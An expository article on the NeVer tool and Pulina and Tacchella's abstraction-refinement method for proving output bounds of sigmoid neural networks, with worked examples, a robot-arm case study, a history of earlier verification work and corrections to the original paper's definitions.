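# NeVer and the abstraction-refinement verification of multilayer perceptrons

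## Multilayer perceptrons and the problem of proving output bounds

NeVer (Neural networks Verifier) is a software tool that tries to prove that a small neural network never produces an output outside chosen limits, whatever input it receives. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella introduced the tool and its method in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) and tested both on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm. The method replaces the network with a coarser version that an automatic solver can handle, then uses the solver to search for a violation of the limits. If the solver finds a violation that the original network doesn't produce, the tool makes the coarser version more precise and searches again.

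Engineers had wanted such proofs for some time. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained of a lack of trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and of methods for specifying a network's task unambiguously. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, found that networks were used in medicine, industrial control and defence, but only in advisory roles, because nobody had yet produced a convincing argument for their safety. At NASA, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, studied the harder case of flight controllers that keep learning in use, and held that these must be proven highly safe and reliable before they could be used in safety-critical work. When Pulina and Tacchella wrote in 2010, industry still limited neural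 networks, with some exceptions, to the lowest safety integrity levels, the grades by which standards rank how dependable a safety function must be.

### The network and its training

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network whose computing units, the neurons, stand in layers, with a connection from every neuron to every neuron of the next layer. Pulina and Tacchella used a simple kind, with an input layer that only passes numbers on, one hidden layer and a single output neuron. Suppose that the network has n inputs x_1, …, x_n and m hidden neurons. Hidden neuron j first forms a weighted sum of the inputs,

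y_j = Σ_i a_ji x_i + b_j,

where a_ji is the weight of the connection from input i and b_j is a constant, the bias. The neuron then applies the sigmoid, or logistic function,

σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at r = 0, where its slope is 1/4. The output neuron adds up the results with weights c_j and a bias d of its own:

ν(x) = Σ_j c_j σ(y_j) + d.

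Everything here except σ is linear. By the universal approximation theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, given enough hidden neurons.

Each sigmoid output σ(y_j) lies between 0 and 1, so ν(x) lies between d plus the sum of the negative c_j and d plus the sum of the positive ones. This bound is usually far too loose, because it lets each hidden neuron take its extreme value regardless of the others. For example, the network ν(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) has one input and two hidden neurons, and the bound puts its output between −1 and 1. The output is in fact always positive and never exceeds 0.245, because both neurons receive the same x. A proof of a tight bound has to account for this dependence between neurons.

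Training sets the weights and biases from examples, each of which pairs an input vector with the correct output, its label. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm, runs the examples through the network, measures the total error and adjusts every weight and bias to reduce it. One such round is an epoch. A network may fit its examples and still go wrong elsewhere, and to estimate how wrong, Pulina and Tacchella used leave-one-out cross-validation. From k examples they trained k networks, each on all the examples but one, and tested each network on the example missing from its training. If t_i is the label of example i and ν^(i) the network trained without it, the estimated generalization error is

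√( (1/k) Σ_i (t_i − ν^(i)(x_i))² ).

This is an average over inputs that resemble the training data, so it can be very small even if the network produces absurd outputs in a small region of its input space.

### The safety property

Pulina and Tacchella call a network safe if its output stays within set limits for every permitted input. The permitted inputs form a box I, in which each x_i may take any value in a closed interval of its own. With safety bounds [l, h], the property reads:

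for every x in I, l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h.

They had in mind quantities for which an out-of-range value is unacceptable in itself, such as the reach of an industrial manipulator, the percentage of a component in a mixture or the dose of a drug.

Testing can find a violation of this property but cannot prove that none exists, because the box contains infinitely many points. A grid with 100 values for each of six inputs has a trillion points, and the output could still violate the bounds between grid points. Random sampling needs fewer points but gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. If a million points drawn uniformly from the box all pass, we can have 95% confidence that violations occupy less than about three millionths of its volume. A small region of violations could remain, and a machine that repeats one movement all day may pass through it on every cycle.

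The alternative is to treat the property as a mathematical statement and prove it. The weighted sums cause little trouble, because efficient algorithms for linear inequalities have existed for decades, but the exponential inside σ is difficult. One reason Pulina and Tacchella gave for avoiding it was that theories of such transcendental functions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every statement in them. That is right for real arithmetic with the sine function, but for the exponential alone the question was still open in 2010. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown in the 1990s that a decision procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a number theory conjecture then unproved, is true. The distinction made little practical difference, because nobody had a usable procedure in either case. Pulina and Tacchella added that even with rational approximations of the real numbers,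 realistic networks could require too much computation.

### Solvers and abstraction

Linear constraints can be handled by an existing tool, the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a Boolean combination of constraints has a solution. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, explains the typical design with the formula x ≥ y and (y > 0 or x > 0) and y ≤ 0. The solver first replaces the inequalities with letters, giving A and (B or C) and not B. A Boolean search then finds truth values that satisfy this formula, with A true, B false and C true. A second component checks whether the corresponding inequalities x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 can hold together. They can, for instance when x = 1 and y = 0, so the formula has a solution. If they could not, the solver would add a constraint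 that rules out that combination and search again, until it found a solution or had no truth values left to try. HySAT, the solver inside NeVer, combines Boolean search with interval reasoning.

A solver can prove that the output stays between l and h by searching for a violation. The constraints describe the network and the input box, and require the output to lie below l or above h. Any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the bound holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

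The remaining obstacle is the sigmoid, which abstraction removes. Abstracting a system means replacing it with a simpler one that allows everything the original does, and usually more. Pulina and Tacchella took the idea from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing computer programs. They replaced the sigmoid curve with a row of boxes that contain it. The resulting abstract network computes with intervals, and its output interval always contains the true output. If the abstract network is proved safe, the concrete network, which uses the real sigmoid, is therefore safe too. However, a violation in the abstract network may result only from the extra values the boxes allow. Pulina and Tacchella call this a spurious counterexample, and their tool responds by narrowing the boxes and running the solver again.

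### The robot-arm case

The 2010 experiments are all based on the Unimate PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six rotating joints. It was once common in factories and was still common in university laboratories when Pulina and Tacchella wrote. The network learns the arm's forward kinematics, which means it predicts the position of the end-effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm, from the six joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella kept only one coordinate of that position, measured in metres from the centre of the robot's workspace.

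They generated 141 training examples with ROBOOP, a robot simulation library. In every example the coordinate lies between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe for motion, so they expected the trained network never to predict a position outside it. The network has three hidden neurons and 25 parameters: 18 weights into the hidden layer, three hidden biases, three output weights and one output bias. Training for 500 epochs took 0.64 seconds. The leave-one-out error was 0.024 m, with a median of 0.020 m and individual errors from 0.00003 m to 0.123 m.

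Pulina and Tacchella remark that such an error would normally count as very satisfactory, but it does not prove that the outputs stay within the bounds. The largest individual error is more than a third of 0.35 m, so a prediction near the edge of the range could easily overshoot. The examples are also sparse, since in six dimensions a grid with only three values per joint has 729 points. NeVer found inputs that push this network's output beyond ±0.35 m, and the tightest bounds it could prove without retraining were ±0.575 m.

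Pulina and Tacchella report no limits for the joint angles. A box large enough to contain all 141 training inputs may also contain joint positions that put the real arm outside ±0.35 m, and for those inputs even a perfectly accurate network would count as unsafe.

### Two objections

In *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, the computer scientist Lindsey Kuper (2016) called the safety property "kind of boring". If an output must stay between l and h, a designer can add a last step that changes any value above h to h and any value below l to l. This clamping takes a line or two of code and gives the same guarantee that NeVer is used to prove, for a network of any size.

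Kuper is right about the property as it stands. Kurd and Kelly had already suggested the same remedy in the safety literature, listing output monitors or bounds among the possible ways to ensure that a network creates no hazardous output. But they also require, separately, that the network has learned the correct function, which a clamp does not ensure. For one input from a NeVer run, the true position of the end-effector was 0.17 m and the network's output was 0.484 m. A clamp would have changed the output to 0.35 m, which is legal but still 0.18 m off, and would have hidden the sign that something was wrong. But a proof of the bounds does not establish accuracy either, since a network that always outputs zero would pass. Unlike a clamp, a verifier provides inputs on which the network misbehaves, which a designer can study or use for retraining.

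There is a better reply, which is that bounding one output is less narrow than it looks. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce any linear inequality on a network's outputs to a question about the sign of a single number, by adding one more linear layer. They had piecewise-linear networks in mind, but the step works for sigmoids too. Suppose an MLP has two outputs, ν_1 and ν_2, which are scores for two classes, and one wants to prove that the first is the larger throughout some box. Their difference is

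ν_1(x) − ν_2(x) = Σ_j (c_1j − c_2j) σ(y_j) + (d_1 − d_2),

which has exactly the form of a one-output MLP. Proving that it stays above zero is a bound problem, and here clamping is no help, because forcing the difference to be positive would simply overrule the classifier. This also answers another of Kuper's doubts, whether the method could apply to classification at all. Pulina and Tacchella themselves moved on in 2011 to a subtler property, local safety, which concerns outputs for inputs close to a training example.

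Kuper's other objection is that the arm needs no machine learning, because anyone who knows the joint angles can calculate the exact position of the end-effector by adding vectors. This is true too, and it makes the arm weak evidence that the method is useful in practice. The arm is still a convenient test bench, because the simulator supplies the correct answer for any input that the verifier finds. Pulina and Tacchella relied on this in their retraining experiments, while acknowledging that MLPs are useful exactly where the target function is unknown. Engineers do also sometimes train a network to imitate a function they already have, because the network is more compact. They did this for aircraft fuel gauges, and that work led to a proof method about ten years before NeVer.

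### Earlier work and the question of priority

Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first investigation of formal verification for "a functional Machine Learning technique". Seven years later, and with the same caveat, Bunel and colleagues credited the first method for simple one-hidden-layer networks to Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at Goodrich Aerospace in Vermont.

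Zakrzewski wanted to get neural networks certified for aviation. Fuel-system software had traditionally used look-up tables, which become cumbersome as the number of inputs grows. A small network can replace a large table if the authorities accept it. In *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) presented a deterministic way to bound the error of such a network against the function it replaces. A patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives the full method. Its European version, *Verfahren zur Überprüfung einer Abbildung eines vortrainierten neuronalen Netzwerks* (2003), lists a priority date of 16 December 1999. The patent covers the kind of network that NeVer handles, with one hidden layer, logistic neurons and inputs from a box. Its first procedure computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output.

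The procedure rests on how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant for ν is a number K such that |ν(v) − ν(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for any two inputs v and z. Because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, the weights supply such a constant directly:

K = (1/4) Σ_j |c_j| √(Σ_i a_ji²).

Zakrzewski lays a uniform grid over the box and evaluates the network at every grid point. Within one cell of the grid, the output can differ from its value at any corner by at most K times the distance to that corner. Averaging these inequalities over all the corners gives, for every x in the cell,

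M − K·D ≤ ν(x) ≤ M + K·D,

where M is the mean of the corner values and D is the largest mean distance that a point of the cell can have from the corners. With a single input, cells of width 0.1, corner values of 0.30 and 0.32 and K = 1, M is 0.31 and D is 0.05, so the output in that cell lies between 0.26 and 0.36. The lowest and highest of these bounds over all the cells hold for the whole box. If they are too loose, one repeats the calculation on a finer grid.

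This proves the safety property from finitely many evaluations. A further procedure establishes accuracy, which no clamp can do, by bounding the difference between the network and the look-up table. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 steps along each axis, two inputs require 441 evaluations, and six inputs, as in the robot-arm case, require about 86 million.

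An older paper, Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), complicates both claims. It describes validity interval analysis, which assigns an interval to each neuron's activation and narrows the intervals by linear programming, forward and backward through the layers, discarding values that cannot occur together. Thrun used it to prove rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", where class C means that the output exceeds a threshold. The proof assumes that the output is at or below the threshold and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the rule holds for every input in the box. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule in general as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that a condition on the input implies a condition on the output of the network N. The safety property is a rule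 of this kind.

Thrun's test case was also the forward kinematics of a robot arm, a five-joint Mitsubishi, modelled by a network with five hidden neurons. The rules separated joint positions that keep the arm's tip above the table from those that would drive it into the table. After 10,000 rules, the proved regions covered 84.4% of the input space, and later rules became increasingly specific as they approached the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Thrun wanted to make networks comprehensible rather than to certify them, which may be why the verification literature overlooked the paper. Pulina and Tacchella cite neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski.

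Rodrigues, Costa and Siegelmann (2001) also applied formal methods in the strict sense to neural networks. In *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks*, they adapted model checking, which proves properties of a system by tracing its possible changes of state, to recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into the network. They could prove, for example, that a computation exists in which a certain state recurs infinitely often, though they had automated the proofs only for networks with integer weights. The word "functional" in Pulina and Tacchella's claim excludes this work because recurrent networks, unlike MLPs, have memory.

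Thrun was the first of these authors to prove statements about the outputs of a sigmoid network, and Zakrzewski was the first to compute two-sided bounds over a whole input domain for certification. Bunel and colleagues' attribution is correct if rule extraction is excluded. Pulina and Tacchella's claim is correct only in a narrower form than they gave it. They were the first of the group to pass a trained, real-valued network to a general-purpose solver and to refine an abstraction until the solver reached a verdict. Their later survey with Leofante and colleagues gives much the same history. It dates the first attempts to the early 2000s, naming Zakrzewski, and treats the 2010 paper as the start of verification by automated reasoning.

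Zakrzewski divides the input space, which has one dimension per input. Pulina and Tacchella instead divide the horizontal axis of the sigmoid, which is one-dimensional however many inputs the network has, and leave the search through the input space to the solver.

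## Replacing the sigmoid with interval boxes

Pulina and Tacchella build the abstract network in the usual order for abstract interpretation. They choose a simpler kind of value to compute with, define how to convert real numbers to such values and back, and then replace the sigmoid.

### Intervals as the abstract domain

The simpler values are closed intervals [a, b], which form the abstract domain. The concrete domain is the real numbers. Pulina and Tacchella write [a, b] ⊑ [c, d] when the first interval lies inside the second, that is, when a ≥ c and b ≤ d.

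Two maps connect the domains. Abstraction, α, turns a set X of real numbers into the smallest interval around it, and concretization, γ, turns an interval back into the set of numbers inside it:

α(X) = [min X, max X],

γ([a, b]) = {x : a ≤ x ≤ b}.

If X is {0, 1, 3}, then α(X) is [0, 3], and γ([0, 3]) contains every number from 0 to 3, including 2, which is not in X. Applying α and then γ keeps every number in the original set and may add others.

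Pulina and Tacchella list four properties of the pair. Both maps preserve containment, X always lies inside γ(α(X)), and α(γ([a, b])) gives back [a, b]. These properties make the pair a Galois connection in the sense of Cousot and Cousot. An equivalent definition of a Galois connection is that α(X) ⊑ [a, b] holds exactly when X ⊆ γ([a, b]), so we can check whether an interval covers a set by comparing end points. The definition of α needs a small correction, because some sets, such as the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, have no minimum. It should use the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, and the abstract domain should include an empty interval and infinite end points. The correction doesn't affect the safety property, because a continuous network on a closed box always attains its smallest and largest output.

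As Cousot (1996) notes, a Galois connection guarantees that a best approximation exists among all the sound ones. For the sigmoid, it is easy to find. Since σ never decreases, the tightest interval for its values on [a, b] is [σ(a), σ(b)]. For the whole network, the tightest interval over the input box runs from the smallest output to the largest, and computing it would already solve the verification problem. Pulina and Tacchella use looser approximations than the best ones for both the sigmoid and the whole network.

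The network has several inputs, so α is extended to sets of vectors by treating each component separately. This gives an interval vector, which is a box with one interval per input. The box records the range of each component but not which values occur together. For example, the set containing only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) becomes the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (0, 1).

An abstract network ν̃ takes an interval vector and returns an interval. It is a consistent abstraction of ν if, for every set X of permitted inputs,

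{ν(x) : x in X} ⊆ γ(ν̃(α(X))).

In other words, the interval that comes out must contain every output that the concrete network produces on X. Most of the verification literature uses the word "sound" for this, as Kuper does. Pulina and Tacchella then state what the solver has to establish. For every interval vector [x] inside the input box I,

ν̃([x]) ⊑ [l, h].

Together with consistency, this abstract safety condition implies that the concrete network's output always stays within [l, h]. The condition is much stronger than the proof requires.

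### The box function

The construction rests on the same fact as Zakrzewski's method: the slope of the sigmoid, σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), never exceeds 1/4. By the mean value theorem, the rise over a step of length p is p times the slope somewhere within the step. Therefore, for every x,

0 ≤ σ(x + p) − σ(x) ≤ p/4.

With p = 0.5, the bound is 0.125. It is nearly exact around the origin, where the sigmoid rises by 0.124 between −0.25 and 0.25. It is loose further out, where the sigmoid rises by only 0.018 between 3 and 3.5.

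Now cut the horizontal axis into steps of length p that begin at the multiples of p. The step containing x begins at

s(x) = p⌊x/p⌋,

where the brackets round down to a whole number. On the step that begins at s, the sigmoid stays between σ(s) and σ(s) + p/4. Those two levels are the bottom and top of a box of width p and height p/4.

Covering the whole sigmoid this way would take infinitely many boxes, so Pulina and Tacchella use a single box for each tail. They define x_0 and x_1 by σ(x_0) = p/4 and σ(x_1) = 1 − p/4, so x_1 = ln(4/p − 1) and x_0 = −x_1. The sigmoid lies in [0, p/4] up to x_0 and in [1 − p/4, 1] from x_1 onward. They allow any positive p, but the tails would meet at p = 2. With p = 0.5, the tails begin at ±1.95 and ten boxes cover the whole curve. Reducing p to 0.05 raises the number of boxes to 178.

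The abstract sigmoid σ̃_p must accept an interval [x_a, x_b] as well as a single number. Its value depends on where the two ends lie:

| Position of the interval | σ̃_p([x_a, x_b]) |
|---|---|
| x_b ≤ x_0 | [0, p/4] |
| x_a ≤ x_0 < x_b < x_1 | [0, σ(s(x_b)) + p/4] |
| x_0 < x_a and x_b < x_1 | [σ(s(x_a)), σ(s(x_b)) + p/4] |
| x_0 < x_a < x_1 ≤ x_b | [σ(s(x_a)), 1] |
| x_1 ≤ x_a | [1 − p/4, 1] |
| x_a ≤ x_0 and x_1 ≤ x_b | [0, 1] |

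To prove consistency, take any x in [x_a, x_b]. Since σ never decreases and s(x_a) ≤ x_a, the value σ(x) is at least σ(s(x_a)). It is also at least 0, and at least 1 − p/4 if x_a ≥ x_1. Since x_b < s(x_b) + p, the value σ(x) is at most σ(s(x_b)) + p/4. It is also at most 1, and at most p/4 if x_b ≤ x_0. Every row of the table pairs one of these lower bounds with one of these upper bounds, so the interval contains σ(x).

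The argument requires only that the sigmoid never decreases and that its slope has a known maximum. It would therefore also work for the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped activation. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, so its boxes would have height p.

### Errors in the printed definition

The table departs in two respects from the definition that Pulina and Tacchella printed. One is that their formula applies σ to ⌊x/p⌋, the number of the step, instead of p⌊x/p⌋, the position where the step begins. At x = 1 with p = 0.5, the step number is 2, so the printed formula gives a lower end of σ(2) = 0.881. The true value, σ(1) = 0.731, is below that, so the box misses the curve and consistency fails. With the factor p restored, the box is [0.731, 0.856]. The paper's drawing for p = 0.5 shows boxes that enclose the curve, which suggests that the error is in the printed formula,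 not in the tool.

The printed definition also omits the last row of the table, which covers intervals that span both tails. Such intervals are common. At p = 0.5, any neuron whose weighted sum can range from −2 to 2 produces one. The only safe output is [0, 1], and adding this case requires no other change to the definition.

Pulina and Tacchella also write that a smaller p always gives an interval inside the one for a larger p. This third statement is false even after these repairs, because the steps for different values of p begin in different places. At x = 0.7, p = 0.5 gives [0.622, 0.747], while p = 0.4 gives [0.599, 0.699], which extends lower. Reducing p can therefore loosen one of the abstract network's bounds slightly at a particular input. The height of the boxes still shrinks in proportion to p, which is enough to prove that refinement eventually succeeds.

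### The abstract network

With the sigmoid replaced, the rest of the network needs only interval arithmetic. To add two intervals, add their lower ends and add their upper ends. To multiply an interval by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative. The abstract network is then the original formula with intervals in place of numbers:

ν̃_p([x]) = Σ_j c_j σ̃_p(Σ_i a_ji [x_i] + b_j) + d.

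Tracing one input through the layers shows that the abstraction is consistent. If every x_i lies in its interval [x_i], the weighted sum y_j lies in the interval given by the same weighted sum of the [x_i]. The box function then returns an interval containing σ(y_j), and the final weighted sum of these intervals contains ν(x).

Pulina and Tacchella describe the result as a Boolean combination of linear arithmetic constraints. The linear part comes from the weighted sums, which the abstraction leaves unchanged. The boxes contribute only constant bounds. If y_j lies in the step that begins at s, the neuron's output can take any value between σ(s) and σ(s) + p/4, wherever y_j falls within that step. The Boolean part is the choice of box for each neuron.

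Boxes enclose the rising sigmoid loosely because their tops and bottoms are flat. A straight line joining the two ends of the curve over a step follows it far more closely. With p = 0.5, the line stays within about 0.003 of the sigmoid, while the box height is 0.125. The line's error also falls with the square of p, whereas the box height falls only in proportion to p. Sloped bounds would still have been linear constraints, so Pulina and Tacchella could have used them without going beyond linear arithmetic.

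Pulina and Tacchella's abstract network is also no smaller than the concrete one, since it keeps every neuron and weight. In the later *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) use the term for a network with fewer neurons, which they build by merging groups of neurons and replacing the weights with sets of possible weights. This makes consistency harder to ensure. In their example, merging two hidden neurons is safe with the activation max(0, x), known as ReLU, but fails with a variant that halves negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Pulina and Tacchella avoid this difficulty by leaving the network's structure unchanged.

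*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides verification methods into constraint-based methods, which give a solver formulas that describe the network, and abstraction-based methods, which run the network on infinite sets of inputs at once. NeVer belongs to both groups.

### Whether the solver needed the boxes

Pulina and Tacchella justified the abstraction partly by the difficulty of reasoning about transcendental functions. But HySAT, the solver they chose, could already accept such functions, so they could have given it the exponential directly. According to the University of Oldenburg's *HySAT* page, support for these functions is the feature that sets HySAT apart from many other solvers.

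Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) later tested that alternative in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, which compared three ways of encoding the sigmoid for iSAT, HySAT's successor. One built the sigmoid from the exponential and basic arithmetic, another added a dedicated sigmoid operation to the solver, and the third used boxes modelled on NeVer's. These boxes have width 0.5 between −8 and 8, with one unbounded piece at each end, making 34 in all. For example, if x lies in [7.5, 8), then y is constrained to [σ(7.5), σ(8)). The top of each box is the sigmoid's value at the right end of the step, so the boxes are tighter than NeVer's. On the step from 1.5 to 2, the box has height 0.063 instead of 0.125.

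Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks, with 24 to 500 hidden neurons, to decide whether a train should brake in an emergency. They ran four checks on each network, with a limit of four hours per run. iSAT finished 36 of the 64 runs with the dedicated operation, 32 with the composed sigmoid and 26 with the boxes. In the check where all the inputs described trains too close together to stop safely, iSAT proved the desired property for two networks with each direct method and for none with the boxes. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many case distinctions burden the Boolean search, though they had not yet investigated this.

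These results weaken the case for boxes but don't settle whether boxes suit NeVer. Grundt and colleagues kept the box width at 0.5, whereas NeVer narrows its boxes when a check fails. Grundt's networks were also far larger than the robot arm's three-neuron network. On some of the runs, the boxes were much faster than the dedicated operation.

Grundt and colleagues also addressed a gap in the earlier consistency proof, which assumes exact real arithmetic. A computer stores σ(s) as a rounded number, and if it rounds a lower end upward, the box can exclude a true value. Their dedicated operation rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so it loses no solutions. Pulina and Tacchella do not discuss rounding in their 2010 paper. The likely error is tiny compared with p/4, but a strict proof has to account for it.

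### How precise the abstraction is

At a single input x, every weighted sum y_j is a single number, and the box function returns an interval of width exactly p/4, in the tails as well as in the middle. Multiplying by c_j scales that width by |c_j|, and addition adds the widths. The abstract output at a single input therefore has width

(p/4) Σ_j |c_j|.

In this formula, precision at a point depends only on p and the output weights, not on the number of inputs or the weights into the hidden layer.

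The formula also shows which bounds a sufficiently fine abstraction can prove. Suppose the concrete network respects [l, h] with a margin m, meaning that l + m ≤ ν(x) ≤ h − m for every permitted x. The abstract output at x contains ν(x), so no part of it lies further from ν(x) than the width of the interval. If that width is at most m, the whole interval fits inside [l, h]. This happens once

p ≤ 4m / Σ_j |c_j|.

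Any bounds that hold with a positive margin m are thus provable in principle, provided the solver can check individual inputs or sufficiently small boxes. If the network's output can exactly reach a bound, m = 0 and the formula gives no p. A coarser p than the formula requires may also succeed, because the true output need not lie at the unfavourable end of its interval.

Pulina and Tacchella do not give the output weights for the robot arm, but their results limit how large those weights can be. NeVer proved the bounds ±0.6 m at the first attempt, with p = 0.5. An interval of width Σ_j |c_j|/8 must therefore have fitted into a range of 1.2 m at every input, so the absolute output weights add up to at most 9.6. With weights this small, p = 0.02 would always be fine enough for a margin of 5 cm.

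### A toy network and the abstract safety condition

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how precision at single inputs differs from precision over a whole domain. Let

ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), for x in [−1, 1].

The output rises steadily from −0.150 at x = −1 to 0.150 at x = 1. Because the output weights are 1 and −1, the abstract output at a single input has width p/2. At x = 1 with p = 0.5, the first neuron receives 2, which lies in the upper tail, and its box is [0.875, 1]. The second receives 1, and its box is [0.731, 0.856]. Their difference is [0.019, 0.269], which has width 0.25 and contains the true value. The true output stays within ±0.2 by a margin of just over 0.05, so p = 0.1, which gives a width of 0.05, is fine enough to prove these bounds at any one input.

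Now evaluate the network once on the whole interval [−1, 1]. Even with the best possible intervals for the sigmoid, the first neuron gives [0.119, 0.881] and the second gives [0.269, 0.731]. Subtracting them gives

[0.119 − 0.731, 0.881 − 0.269] = [−0.612, 0.612],

which is about four times as wide as the true range. The upper end would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second. With NeVer's boxes at p = 0.5 the result is worse still, [−0.856, 0.731], because the first neuron's interval spans both tails and gives [0, 1].

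This is the same dependence between neurons that made the simplest output bound too loose. It is known in interval arithmetic as the dependency problem, and *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* points out that it can become severe as the number of layers grows. Making p smaller does not help. As p approaches zero, the result for the toy network approaches ±0.612, not ±0.150.

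The abstract safety condition requires ν̃_p([x]) ⊑ [l, h] for every interval vector [x] inside I, including I itself. Interval evaluation preserves inclusion, so an input box never gives an output interval that extends beyond the one for a larger box containing it. Interval sums and products have this property, and so does the repaired box function, because moving an end of its argument outward never moves the matching end of its result inward. If the condition holds for I, it therefore holds for every box inside I. Read literally, the condition reduces to a single evaluation over the whole domain, and the toy network fails it at ±0.2 for every p.

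The safety proof needs much less. It is enough to find some collection of boxes that together cover I, each with an abstract output inside [l, h], because every permitted input then lies in at least one of them. For the toy network, cutting the domain into equal pieces quickly reduces the error, here again with the best possible intervals for the sigmoid:

| Pieces | Bounds obtained |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.612 |
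| 2 | ±0.381 |
| 4 | ±0.258 |
| 20 | ±0.170 |
| True range | ±0.150 |

With NeVer's boxes at p = 0.1, the 20 pieces give ±0.195, which proves the bounds ±0.2.

The robot-arm results suggest that HySAT searched in this finer way, over single inputs or small boxes. NeVer found an input that takes the network beyond ±0.55 m, so the proved bound of ±0.575 m exceeds a value the network actually produces by less than 5%. One pass over the whole domain would rarely give such a tight bound. The running times also suggest a finer search. A single pass through the three-neuron network takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, but one check with a very small p took HySAT about 27 hours.

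The counterexamples are further evidence that HySAT did not return the whole domain every time. NeVer tests the midpoint of the box HySAT returns, and for the bounds ±0.35 m it found seven spurious counterexamples before a real one. If HySAT had returned the whole domain each time, NeVer would have tested the same midpoint in every round and got the same output from the concrete network, so the eighth result could not have differed from the first.

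We can only infer that HySAT worked this way, because Pulina and Tacchella do not print the constraints they gave it. The tight bound does not prove it, since a single pass could also be tight if each input pushed the contributions of all three hidden neurons in the same direction. One corner of the domain would then maximize all three contributions at once. An arm's position does not generally depend on its joint angles so simply, but it might over a small range of angles.

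## How HySAT checks the abstract network

Pulina and Tacchella encode the abstract network and its input domain as constraints for HySAT, and add a constraint that holds only if the output leaves the safety bounds.

The toy network ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows what such a list can look like. Take p = 0.5 and the bounds ±0.4. Write y_1 and y_2 for the two weighted sums, z_1 and z_2 for the outputs of the hidden neurons, and o for the output of the network. Some of the constraints are then:

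| Part of the problem | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Input domain | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Weighted sums | y_1 = 2x and y_2 = x |
| A box of the first neuron | if 0.5 ≤ y_1 < 1, then 0.622 ≤ z_1 ≤ 0.747 |
| The next box | if 1 ≤ y_1 < 1.5, then 0.731 ≤ z_1 ≤ 0.856 |
| The upper tail | if y_1 ≥ 1.946, then 0.875 ≤ z_1 ≤ 1 |
| Network output | o = z_1 − z_2 |
| Violation of the bounds | o < −0.4 or o > 0.4 |

The full list has ten implications per neuron, one for each box. The solver treats each implication as a set of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, the lower end of the first box in the table becomes "y_1 < 0.5, or y_1 ≥ 1, or z_1 ≥ 0.622".

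In this encoding, x stands for a single number, so the solver looks for one input at which the abstract network can break the bounds. If the network were instead evaluated once over the whole domain, its output would exceed the bounds ±0.4 no matter how small p is.

### Narrowing, splitting and backtracking

HySAT uses an algorithm called iSAT, in which the Boolean search controls the arithmetic reasoning directly, as Fränzle, Herde and colleagues (2007) explain in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*. A typical SMT solver leaves the arithmetic to a separate component. HySAT keeps an interval for every variable, and its search treats a bound such as x < 0.5 like a true-or-false variable.

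The algorithm alternates between deduction and decision. In a deduction step, the solver uses interval constraint propagation to remove values that cannot satisfy some constraint, until nothing changes or an interval becomes empty. If nothing changes, the solver makes a decision by splitting one variable's interval and continuing in one of the parts. If an interval becomes empty, the current part contains no solution, so the solver undoes the decision and tries an unexplored part. If none remains, the constraints have no solution.

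Suppose that, on the toy network, the solver first tries the alternative o > 0.4. Since z_1 and z_2 lie between 0 and 1, their difference can exceed 0.4 only if z_1 > 0.4 and z_2 < 0.6. The condition on z_2 excludes every box of the second neuron from y_2 = 0.5 upward, so x < 0.5. The condition on z_1 excludes every box of the first neuron below y_1 = −0.5, because their tops all lie under 0.4, so x ≥ −0.25. Deduction then stalls because the remaining range of x covers three boxes of the first neuron and two of the second, and the implication for a single box has no effect until y lies entirely inside that box.

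The solver therefore splits the range, say at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the second neuron is in one box and z_2 is at least 0.5. Then z_1 would have to exceed 0.9, but with y_1 below 1 it cannot exceed 0.747. If x is between −0.25 and 0, both neurons are in a single box, z_1 is at most 0.503 and z_2 is at least 0.377, so their difference is at most 0.126, which is below 0.4. Neither part contains a solution. The solver rules out the alternative o < −0.4 in the same way after one split, so the abstract network is safe for ±0.4.

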